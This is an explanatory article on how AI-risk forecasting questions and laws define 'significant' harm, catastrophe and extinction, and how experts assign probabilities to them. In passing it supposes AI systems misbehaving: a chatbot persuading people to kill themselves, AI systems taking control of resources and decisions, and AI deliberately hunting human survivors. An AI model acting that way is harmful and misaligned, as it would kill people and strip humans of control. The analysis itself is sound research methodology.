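# How forecasting questions about AI risk define "significant" and how experts put probabilities on them

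## What a forecasting question about AI risk has to settle

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a written rule, called its resolution criteria, for answering it later. The question "resolves" when somebody applies the rule and declares the answer yes or no. Prediction platforms and research institutes put such questions to experts and practised forecasters, who answer with probabilities. Many of the questions now concern artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it might do.

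The claim "AI risk will be significant by 2030" is too vague to settle. In January 2031, one person could cite a string of cyberattacks as evidence that it was right, and another could cite the absence of any disaster as evidence that it was wrong. The claim doesn't define "significant", and "by 2030" may mean before that year starts or before it ends. It also predicts a risk rather than an event, and the outcome alone can't show how high the risk was, since a high risk may lead to no harm and a low one may still end badly. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, include a check for such problems called the "Clairvoyance Test". The writer imagines putting the question to a clairvoyant, who must be able to say definitely whether the thing happened. One of the platform's examples of a question that struggles with the test is whether an AI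 will exhibit a goal that its creators did not supply. The 2030 claim also fails, because even a clairvoyant who knew every event of the decade would have to ask what the speaker meant.

### "Significant" in two official texts

Official definitions can be just as loose. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", but it doesn't specify the proportion. A reader could defend either 1% of the world's population (some 80 million people) or 0.1% (some 8 million) as significant. This vagueness matters little for the survey behind the report, which asked over 1,300 experts in August and September 2025 to assess the likely severity of global risks over one, two and ten years. Severity ratings never resolve, so they need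 no resolution rule, but this also means that no later event can show a respondent to have been right or wrong.

The second text, the EU's AI Act, is a law that places extra duties on general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) when they carry "systemic risk". The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers risks specific to the most capable models and "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". The impact may also come from actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or "the society as a whole". The amending regulation of July 2026, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), changes other definitions in the article but not this one. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists systemic risks such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but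 like the definition, it gives no amounts.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains how regulators decide which models fall into the category. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model by decision. A company can check the number, but it measures the computing used to train a model, so a forecast of how many models will pass 10^25 doesn't predict harm.

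The Act's definition of a "serious incident" comes closer to what a forecaster needs. It begins with the death of a person, which can be counted, although several of the other entries use the word "serious" again.

### Repairing a draft

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a draft question that appeared in June 2025 on the forecasting platform of RAND, a US research organisation. It gives a rough threshold, "millions" of deaths, and a period, "within the next ten years". Its description is just a link to a CNN article from June 2023, and it has no resolution criteria. The 50% beside each answer is a starting value, not anybody's estimate. Five parts of the draft need work.

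**The kind of harm.** The draft names deaths, which makes it more specific than the 2030 claim. Other questions about AI risk concern money, infrastructure or political control, and someone who fears one of these may give another a low probability. The word "event" is less clear. A pandemic kills in waves over years, and a war kills partly through hunger and closed hospitals. The criteria have to state whether such deaths count and when the counting stops.

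The question needs a numerical threshold, because "millions" could mean one million or, read strictly, two. Once the question has a number, "major" and "catastrophic" are unnecessary, and they may make a forecaster wonder whether an event could kill a million people without being major. The threshold here is one million deaths, though there are arguments for much lower and much higher ones.

"Will AI cause" is the hardest phrase in the draft question to define. If a chatbot helps a terrorist group get past one difficulty in making a pathogen, and the group then kills people with it, the draft gives no basis for answering yes or no. The question writer can require that the deaths would not have occurred without the AI system, or accept a smaller contribution. The two versions may deserve very different probabilities.

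A forecasting question needs a fixed end date. The draft took answers from 10 June to 10 July 2025, so "the next ten years" ends on a different date depending on when a forecaster answered. Metaculus tells writers to include an explicit date and time zone in the text. Writers also have to choose whether the deadline applies to the start of the event or to the death toll reaching the threshold.

**The source or person who decides.** The draft names neither. The best source is an authoritative published figure, with a fallback in case publication stops. That may be feasible for deaths, but somebody will have to judge whether an AI system was responsible. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes two general options. A writer can either put the details into the rule beforehand or state principles and set up a procedure for filling in details as needed. A ten-year question about a changing technology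 probably needs some of both. Whoever runs it also needs to be willing to spend time resolving it. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but it makes an exception for important ones. A question that requires investigating the causes of a million deaths would need that exception.

A repaired version could run as follows:

> Will an event begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036 (UTC) that kills at least one million people within 24 months of its start, and that would have killed fewer than one million without the output or action of an AI system? Deaths from hunger or lack of medical care count if the event brought them about. The death toll is the World Health Organization's central estimate or, if it has published none by 31 December 2039, the median of the estimates in peer-reviewed journals. If neither estimate exists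 by then, the question resolves no. A panel of five, named by the platform before the question opens, decides by majority whether the event meets the AI condition.

Detailed definitions are dull to read, and most of the detail covers cases that will probably never arise. But they mean that two forecasters who give different answers disagree mostly about the world rather than about what the question means. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that unclear definitions explain some of the dispute over when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They conclude that a substantial part of the dispute remains even among people with similar training who look at the same data.

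### What the percentage means

A forecaster who answers 4% to the repaired question is reporting a subjective probability, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. In betting terms, this person considers 4 dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the answer is yes, though they may not want the ticket, since money might be worth little after the event. Two people with different information can hold different subjective probabilities without either being mistaken, but each person's own probabilities must be consistent. For example, a forecaster can't consistently give a million deaths by 2030 a higher probability than a million deaths by 2036.

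Forecasts use numbers instead of phrases such as "a real possibility", which readers interpret differently. Sherman Kent, an early head of analysis at the CIA, urged his colleagues to use numbers decades ago. The intelligence community has since followed his advice, according to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, and the benefit is that people can measure the accuracy of clear forecasts.

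Part of that measurement is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 70% each time and the true rate is 60%. Over ten questions, chance alone moves the observed share by about 15 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation), which hides the error. Over a hundred, it moves the share by about 5 points, and the error begins to show. Accuracy also requires more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

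Checking forecasts against outcomes is of little use for rare disasters. Suppose one expert gives the repaired question a probability of 1% and another gives it 5%, and the event does not happen in the ten-year period. The first expert had put 99% on that outcome and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

Researchers ask experts for probabilities because past events provide too little data. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but no AI system has yet killed a million people, and a short period without such an event barely constrains the probability of one. Ten years without an event are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any yearly chance up to about 26%. Even that calculation assumes that the next ten years will resemble the last ten, which hardly anyone in the field believes. Experts therefore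 have to judge from related evidence, such as what current systems can do, how past pandemics spread and how quickly governments react. The need for their judgement does not show that it is accurate, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

Studies of AI risk usually draw on two groups, domain experts and superforecasters. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject. They include machine-learning researchers, specialists in AI safety or policy, and sometimes biologists or economists. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people answered questions about world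 politics, and the project gave the title to the exceptionally accurate ones, as *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* recounts. According to the same article, it takes around 100 separate questions to identify skill reliably. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) explains that consistency over many questions matters because it reduces the role of luck.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* uses tournament data to study whether knowledge or skill with probabilities makes the better forecaster. Domain experts understand the mechanisms of AI catastrophe, but few have a scored forecasting record, and some chose their field because the danger already worried them. Superforecasters have such a record, but they earned it on questions that resolved soon and often concerned familiar kinds of events. A good record on elections and ceasefires is some evidence of care with probabilities, but it is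 unclear how much of that care carries over to a 2% chance of something without precedent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes that organisers combine the two groups and train participants to make judgements below 1% before asking for any.

### Clean resolution against relevance

The repaired question would resolve no even after a disaster bad enough to stop the World Health Organization and every journal from publishing. The wording could be changed to cover that case, but the problem is general. The more a rule relies on things that are easy to check, the less it may capture what people fear.

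Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose rules do not settle the answer, from misaligned ones, whose rules settle it in a way that departs from the question's purpose. His example of misalignment is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a similar case on the US prediction market Kalshi, involving a question about student-debt forgiveness. The relief came, but not through the executive order or law that the rules required, and many traders lost money. To help prevent such cases, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check for whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim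 than the criteria.

If forecasters foresee a gap between a question's wording and its intent, and forecast by the wording, the person who asked gets a number about the wrong thing. If they forecast by the intent, that person gets useful information, but the forecasters lose points or money. Gil therefore sees some use for ambiguity. Where a tight rule would probably miss the point, a trusted arbiter with room for discretion may do better. Forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision too, as they would with the panel in the repaired question.

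Question writers can also avoid the difficulty by asking something else. A user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative suggested replacing the draft with a question about what percentage of countries will adopt AI regulations to prevent at least one class of catastrophe. That question would be far easier to resolve if "adopt" were defined, but the answer would be only weak evidence about the chance of mass death.

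Karger and colleagues treat the tension as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend a portfolio: some questions that resolve cleanly but have a doubtful bearing on the danger, and others that plainly matter but are hard to resolve. The two kinds can support each other if the short-term questions are good early indicators. To find out which are, the authors propose asking a panel for conditional forecasts, that is, probabilities on the assumption that something else happens. Let X be the distant outcome and A the near one. Each panellist gives the probability of X if A happens and if it does not, and the organisers compute

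Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average of the two standard deviations),

where the standard deviations measure how far the panellists differ within each case and ε is a small constant. A high ratio means that learning A would move the panel a long way and leave its members in fair agreement. In the paper's invented illustration, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. The panel gives X 45% if A happens and 10% if it does not. With a spread of ten points in each case, the ratio comes to about 3.5. If A is instead a Red Sox victory in the World Series, X gets 15% either way and the ratio is zero.

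The indicator must also have a fair chance of occurring. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change a panel's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but its estimated probability is below 0.001%, so a question about it would almost always resolve no and the panel would learn little. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea would change the estimate less but are much more likely. The ratio also reflects only the panel's beliefs about how the near event is linked to the distant one. If all the panel's members share a mistaken theory of how AI could become dangerous, a useless indicator can score very well.

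## How many deaths or dollars count as significant

The repaired question's threshold of one million deaths is in the middle of the range used in the main surveys. That range runs from 50 deaths, fewer than a single airliner crash can kill, to the death of nearly everyone alive.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Metaculus has two similar questions. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths "and/or" $1 billion in economic damage, and a companion question raises this to 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion.

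*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much higher death toll. It defined "catastrophic" harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something comparable in areas such as privacy and democracy. The study asked 272 experts how much harm 24 AI risks might do within five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in repeated anonymous rounds and see one another's reasons.

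Two other definitions count only people. Both come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters. The XPT defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. LEAP also has a question that uses the 10% definition.

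California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set numerical thresholds. Both require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The California law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The amended RAISE Act uses the same numbers, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

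| Where the threshold applies | People | Money | Period | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AI-driven harm event | at least 50 deaths | $100 billion | before the end of 2050 | $2 billion |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion, property only | no deadline | about $20 million per casualty |
| Metaculus, 100-death question | at least 100 deaths | at least $1 billion (2021 dollars) | before 2032 | $10 million |
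| Metaculus, 1,000-death question | at least 1,000 deaths | at least $200 billion (2021 dollars) | before 2032 | $200 million |
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | 2025–2030 | $100,000 |
| XPT and LEAP, catastrophe | more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million) within five years | none | several horizons up to 2100 | none |
| XPT, extinction | fewer than 5,000 people left | none | by 2030, 2050 or 2100 | none |

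The rows are ordered from the fewest deaths to the most, but the dollar thresholds don't rise in the same order. LEAP's "harm event" and the Delphi study's "catastrophic" harm have the same dollar threshold, although their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. The dollar threshold for the 1,000-death question is twice that for the million-death one.

### Dollars per death

The last column is the money threshold divided by the death threshold. It is $2 billion per death for LEAP ($100 billion over 50 deaths) and $100,000 per death for the Delphi study ($100 billion over a million deaths). When US government agencies weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save, they use values somewhat above $10 million per life, and only the 100-death question has a ratio close to that.

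The ratio between the money and death thresholds determines which one a growing disaster reaches first, though the question writers may not have intended to set an exchange rate between dollars and deaths. A disaster that costs $1 million for every person it kills would reach LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths when damage reached $50 million, a two-thousandth of LEAP's money threshold. In the Delphi study, the same disaster would reach the $100 billion threshold first, at 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the study's threshold of one million deaths.

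The two state laws show how the ratio of dollars to casualties can change without anyone discussing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. New York's original act set it at 100 or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states then lowered the number to "more than 50" but kept the $1 billion threshold, which doubled the implied figure from about $10 million per casualty to about $20 million. Casualties here include serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed no one would qualify.

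Some question writers state an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a play-money prediction market, counts each death as $10 million and adds it to the other damage. An incident that kills 60 people and destroys $500 million of property would total $1.1 billion and resolve the question yes. The 100-death question on Metaculus has almost the same numbers in its title, but it would resolve no because the incident meets neither the death threshold nor the dollar threshold. Adding the two kinds of harm avoids that odd result, but the writer has to defend a dollar value for a life, and another writer might well choose a different one. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, from a set of questions by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, treats a thousand deaths as equivalent to a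 billion dollars, or $1 million per death.

Nobody can compare a threshold in deaths with one in dollars without an agreed rate for converting between them. Hadshar's summary lists the XPT forecasts alongside several others, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems doing more than $1 trillion of damage. Hadshar cautions in a footnote that the definitions may differ. $1 trillion is equivalent to 500 deaths at LEAP's rate and 10 million at the Delphi study's rate.

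### What "or" does to the probability

A forecaster who answers a question about deaths or dollars is giving one number for two possible events. If D is the event that the deaths reach their threshold and M is the event that the money does, then

P(D or M) = P(D) + P(M) − P(D and M).

If a question counts either deaths or dollar losses as significant, the combined probability is at least as high as the larger of the two separate probabilities and no higher than their sum. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that some AI risk kills more than a million people in five years and a 12% chance that it causes more than $100 billion in losses. The expert's answer to the combined question should be between 12% and 13%. A reader who takes that answer as the chance of "catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths" will overestimate the probability the expert gives to mass death about twelvefold.

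In the Delphi study, the dollar threshold is probably easier to reach than the death threshold. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and a severe pandemic would probably cause it long before a million people had died. This is harder to judge because the study's severity table, on a page by MIT FutureTech, describes the same level as "Economic collapse to global economic collapse". An expert who relied on that description would have had a far worse outcome in mind than one who relied on the dollar figure. The level below ends at $10 billion, so the table has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

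The table has ten columns for different kinds of harm, and experts were to use the highest level reached in any column, so one harm is enough for an outcome to reach a given level. If each harm had a 1% chance of reaching that level, the combined chance would be 1% if the ten always occurred together and about 9.6% if they were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Saeri and colleagues concede that harms on the same level may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which shares a level with a million deaths, might belong nearer to 100 million, and that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify. They also point out that the XPT's probabilities are lower partly because its threshold is 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. The definitions also differ in that the XPT's has no financial criterion.

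For LEAP's harm event, the death threshold is probably easier to reach than the dollar threshold. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A failure in a power grid or a hospital network could kill 50 people while causing far less than $100 billion in damage, so the experts' median of 62% may be largely a forecast about 50 deaths. This is uncertain because cyberattacks usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. The organisers could find out by asking about each threshold separately and then about the two combined, which would add two questions to the survey.

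Undated copies of the two Metaculus pages show a community forecast of 75% for the 100-death question, from 135 forecasters, and 25% for the 1,000-death question, from 36. The higher thresholds clearly explain some of the difference, and the different groups of forecasters may too. But the death threshold is 10 times higher in the second question and the dollar threshold is 200 times higher, so we can't tell from these two forecasts which increase had more effect.

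### One incident or a running total

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Manifold's billion-dollar question all count only harm from a single incident. This rule keeps everyday accidents from adding up to a disaster, but "single incident" is hard to define for software. A faulty medical system installed in a thousand hospitals could kill one patient in each over a year, and those deaths would share a cause but not a time or place.

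Manifold's list of qualifying examples includes a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths would presumably follow separate conversations, perhaps months apart. If they count as one incident, it is because they share a cause, and the deaths in the thousand hospitals should then count as one incident too. A forecaster who pictured a single event, such as an explosion, would give a lower probability than one who accepted the chatbot example.

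Carlini's question instead adds up all the deaths and damage within three days. If self-driving cars become common, every death for which they are at fault will count towards the total. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or almost 10,000 every three days. If self-driving cars did all the driving and caused a tenth as many deaths, they would still kill nearly 1,000 people every three days. A version of the question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths would then be close to resolving yes, even though AI was saving about a million lives a year. Carlini may have wanted to know the total, but it is a poor measure of whether AI has made people less safe.

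The Delphi experts judged how much harm each risk would do "over the next 5 years", with no rule that the harm had to come from a single incident, so the question most naturally refers to total harm. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even without growth, that would come to a little over $100 billion in five years, in one country alone. Only losses caused by AI would count, but as criminals adopt AI tools, ordinary fraud could eventually add up to a "catastrophic" outcome without any identifiable disaster.

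### How quickly the harm must happen

A question's horizon is the date by which the event must happen, and its time window limits how long the harm itself may take. Carlini's window is three days and the XPT's is five years. Under the XPT's 10% definition, a catastrophe could happen at any point up to 2100, but the deaths must occur within a single five-year period.

Slow harms, however large they become, can't meet a condition that requires 10% of humanity to die within five years. Climate change could in principle kill hundreds of millions of people over a century through heat, hunger and displacement without meeting it, and the XPT's tables of catastrophic risk don't list climate change. An AI-driven economic decline that shortened lives over several generations wouldn't meet the condition either.

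The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a commentary on the tournament, estimates that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. It concludes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify. So a forecaster who starts from the historical record will find few or no past cases to count, partly because of the five-year window.

### Which dollars count

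The Metaculus questions set their thresholds in 2021 dollars, so the thresholds rise with prices. A billion 2021 dollars is now about $1.2 billion. The state laws don't adjust for inflation. Unless LEAP's rules do, its $100 billion threshold will be worth about $62 billion in today's money when the question closes at the end of 2050, assuming 2% inflation a year.

Questions also differ over whether a fall in share prices counts as damage. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. If market losses counted toward the threshold, this one would have exceeded it several times over, though nobody would call it an AI disaster. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude losses in the value of equity from damage to property. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post about the Manifold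 question, notes that the question similarly counts only direct damage, so a fall in a company's share price due to a damaged reputation doesn't count.

Even without market losses, it's unclear what "economic damage" covers. If an AI error shuts a port for a month, the damage to the cranes may be trivial while factories elsewhere lose billions because parts don't arrive. Metaculus' phrase "economic damage" seems to include the factories' losses. The state laws instead count damage to or loss of "property", and although they define this as tangible or intangible, it isn't obvious that income a factory never earned would qualify. The same incident could therefore pass the billion-dollar threshold on Metaculus but not in California.

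Even a threshold in constant dollars can become easier to reach if ordinary losses grow. The FBI put losses from cyber-enabled crime at $10.3 billion in 2022, and its figure for 2025 was more than twice that. A $1 billion attack would have been about a tenth of the 2022 total but only a twentieth of the 2025 total. LEAP's experts expect the total to more than double again by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly, so an attack of that size may no longer be considered a catastrophe by then.

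Legislators can revise a threshold, but somebody has to propose the change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review certain definitions every year, including "frontier model", which depends on computing power, but not "catastrophic risk". The office that administers New York's RAISE Act will publish an annual report from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act. Thresholds in forecasting questions are harder to revise, because a platform can't change the threshold of an open question without altering what people have already forecast. A question writer who expects losses to grow could define the threshold as a share of something that grows with them, such as world output.

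### Ten per cent of humanity

The 10% definition sets the threshold for deaths as a share of the population, so it means the same in 2030 and in 2100, whereas a fixed number of deaths would become a smaller or larger part of humanity as the population changed. The threshold is also high enough to exclude any disaster in living memory, so forecasters are unlikely to confuse a catastrophe in this sense with a year of unusually many deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a pandemic would have to be about fifty times as deadly to reach 10%.

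The question's high threshold is also its main weakness. A disaster that killed 100 million people would be among the worst in history, but the question would still resolve no. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before any catastrophe could reach 10%. These forecasters could give a low probability and still expect AI to kill a great many people, so their forecasts are not reassurance about AI in general.

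Small differences in wording also change how many deaths a question requires. LEAP's question is whether more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. Roughly 60 million people die every year from all causes, so between 3% and 4% of those alive at the start would die in any case. The institute presumably means deaths caused by the catastrophe, but if a forecaster took the wording literally, the catastrophe would need to kill only another 6% or 7%. A Metaculus question cited in Hadshar's summary is instead whether an AI catastrophe reduces the human population by more than 10%. This threshold is harder to reach because births offset some of the deaths. The population currently grows by about 70 million a year. If that growth otherwise continued, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people over five years would leave the population only about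 450 million smaller, a fall of 5% or 6%.

### Fewer than 5,000 people

Extinction ordinarily means that nobody is left. A threshold of 5,000 people is probably meant to include a world in which a few scattered groups survive but humanity is effectively finished. It also means forecasters don't have to estimate whether the last few people would survive.

The extinction threshold remains extremely hard to reach. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about 8 million people, 1,600 times the threshold of 5,000. Astral Codex Ten argues that a nuclear war would very probably spare people in bunkers and on remote islands, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some islands or an uncontacted tribe in the Amazon. Sceptics in the tournament similarly argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort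 needed to kill them. The blog suggests in reply that AI, unlike a virus, could deliberately hunt for survivors.

The range between the two definitions is enormous. An event that killed 11% of humanity and one that killed 99.9% would both count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, although civilisation might recover from the first within decades and never from the second. The XPT's domain experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 four times the probability they gave extinction, so much of what they feared falls within this range, but their answers don't show where in it.

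The extinction question has no five-year window, so a slow decline would count if AI caused it and the population fell below 5,000 by the deadline. A follow-up survey asked about "human extinction" without giving a population threshold, so a respondent who took the phrase literally would have been answering a stricter question than the tournament's.

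## Existential catastrophe and loss of control

Suppose that in 2060 a government uses AI surveillance and automated police to take permanent control of the whole world. Nobody dies in the takeover, and more people are alive in 2100 than today. A question that uses the 10% or 5,000-person definition would resolve no. It would also resolve no if AI systems came to own nearly everything and make every important decision, while people lived on whatever the systems left them. Many people who worry about AI consider such outcomes about as bad as extinction, because they would last for the rest of history.

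The wider category is usually called "existential catastrophe". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the ways of defining it. She starts with the extinction of the human species and corrects this to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She adds "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She drops the reference to the human species because our descendants might evolve into another species, or something equally intelligent and sentient might replace us, and neither change need be a loss from an impartial point of view. A forecaster who used this definition for AI would need a view on machine consciousness, since a world of conscious machines without humans might not count as a catastrophe.

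The corrected version still leaves out some of the worst cases. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide tyranny, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. To include them, she defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She concedes that this definition works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Some moral views deny that, including some that give strong priority to reducing suffering.

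### Actual and expected losses

A definition of this kind must also specify whether "bad" refers to what actually happens or to what people could expect at the time. One of Greaves's candidate definitions uses what actually happens, and counts any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This is awkward for a forecasting question because the world tyranny would look like an existential catastrophe in 2061, but would turn out not to have been one if it collapsed in 2300. The definition may also count innocent acts as existential catastrophes. In Greaves's example, helping somebody across the road changes who is later born, which leads to a tyranny a century later.

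The alternative is to count a large loss of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. A panel could apply this in 2061. Suppose its members value a free future at 100 and a permanent tyranny at 5. A member who thinks the regime has a 90% chance of being permanent gets an expected value of 14.5 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100), a loss of more than 85%. A member who puts the chance at 40% gets 62, a loss of 38%, and may not consider that a "large fraction". The panel can answer in time, but its answer depends on its members' beliefs and values.

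Other definitions refer to the loss of humanity's "potential". Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", these definitions are equivalent to the expected-value approach.

### Two survey wordings

Two surveys from 2021 put broad definitions to people who work on AI risk. One of them, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Sam Clarke and co-authors, used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The survey attributed a catastrophe to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One example was a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A world that rejected AI out of fear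 and stagnated for ever could therefore count, as could a world that AI destroyed. A reader objected to combining catastrophes from too much AI with catastrophes from too little. One of the co-authors defended the choice but agreed that the instructions should have made it clear.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoided the word "catastrophe". In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, he first asked how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome is as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

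Clarke's question covers deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that don't do what people intended, so anyone answering both surveys should give it at least as high a probability as Bensinger's second question. But estimates were lower in Clarke's survey, where 75 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger asked about 117 people, and the 44 who answered gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

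People involved in the two surveys suggested several reasons for the difference in their results. "Drastically less than it could have been" may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe", which some respondents probably took to mean extinction despite the definition. MIRI staff, who are unusually pessimistic about AI, made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked but only 1 of 43 in Clarke's survey. This can't fully explain the difference, because Bensinger's median was still 26% without the MIRI staff and those who gave no employer. Clarke's survey may also have made low answers seem more normal, because respondents chose from a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger asked for a number.

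"Drastically" was also open to interpretation. One reader wondered whether a future 99.9% as good as possible would count, since 0.1% of a vast future might still be a lot of value. Bensinger had meant a large relative loss, so he would count losing a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could reach as an existential catastrophe, but not losing a single galaxy. A respondent who assumed that at least half the value had to be lost would have been estimating the chance of something much rarer.

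Even people who accept the same definition may have different events in mind. Clarke and his co-authors asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the explanation. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for the five named scenarios, which included war and misuse, and 20% for "other scenarios".

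### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. A version of the paper later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

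The organisers recruited 22 people in two camps. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. The organisers found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organisers chose participants who disagreed, the size of the gap between the camps is not evidence of how divided experts are in general.

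The sceptics first read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Over eight weeks, the two camps argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this with numbers, unlike Clarke and Bensinger. They counted either the extinction of humanity or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. "Humanity" meant biological humans and their descendants, but the organisers made an exception for a future in which everyone chooses to become digital.

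World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economy would have to shrink by 99%. If the survivors of Greaves's nuclear war lived on $2 a day and never recovered, a population of up to about 1.4 billion would meet the economic condition. Her other two cases would probably not count, because a tyranny could have a large economy, and so could a billion prosperous people on a damaged planet.

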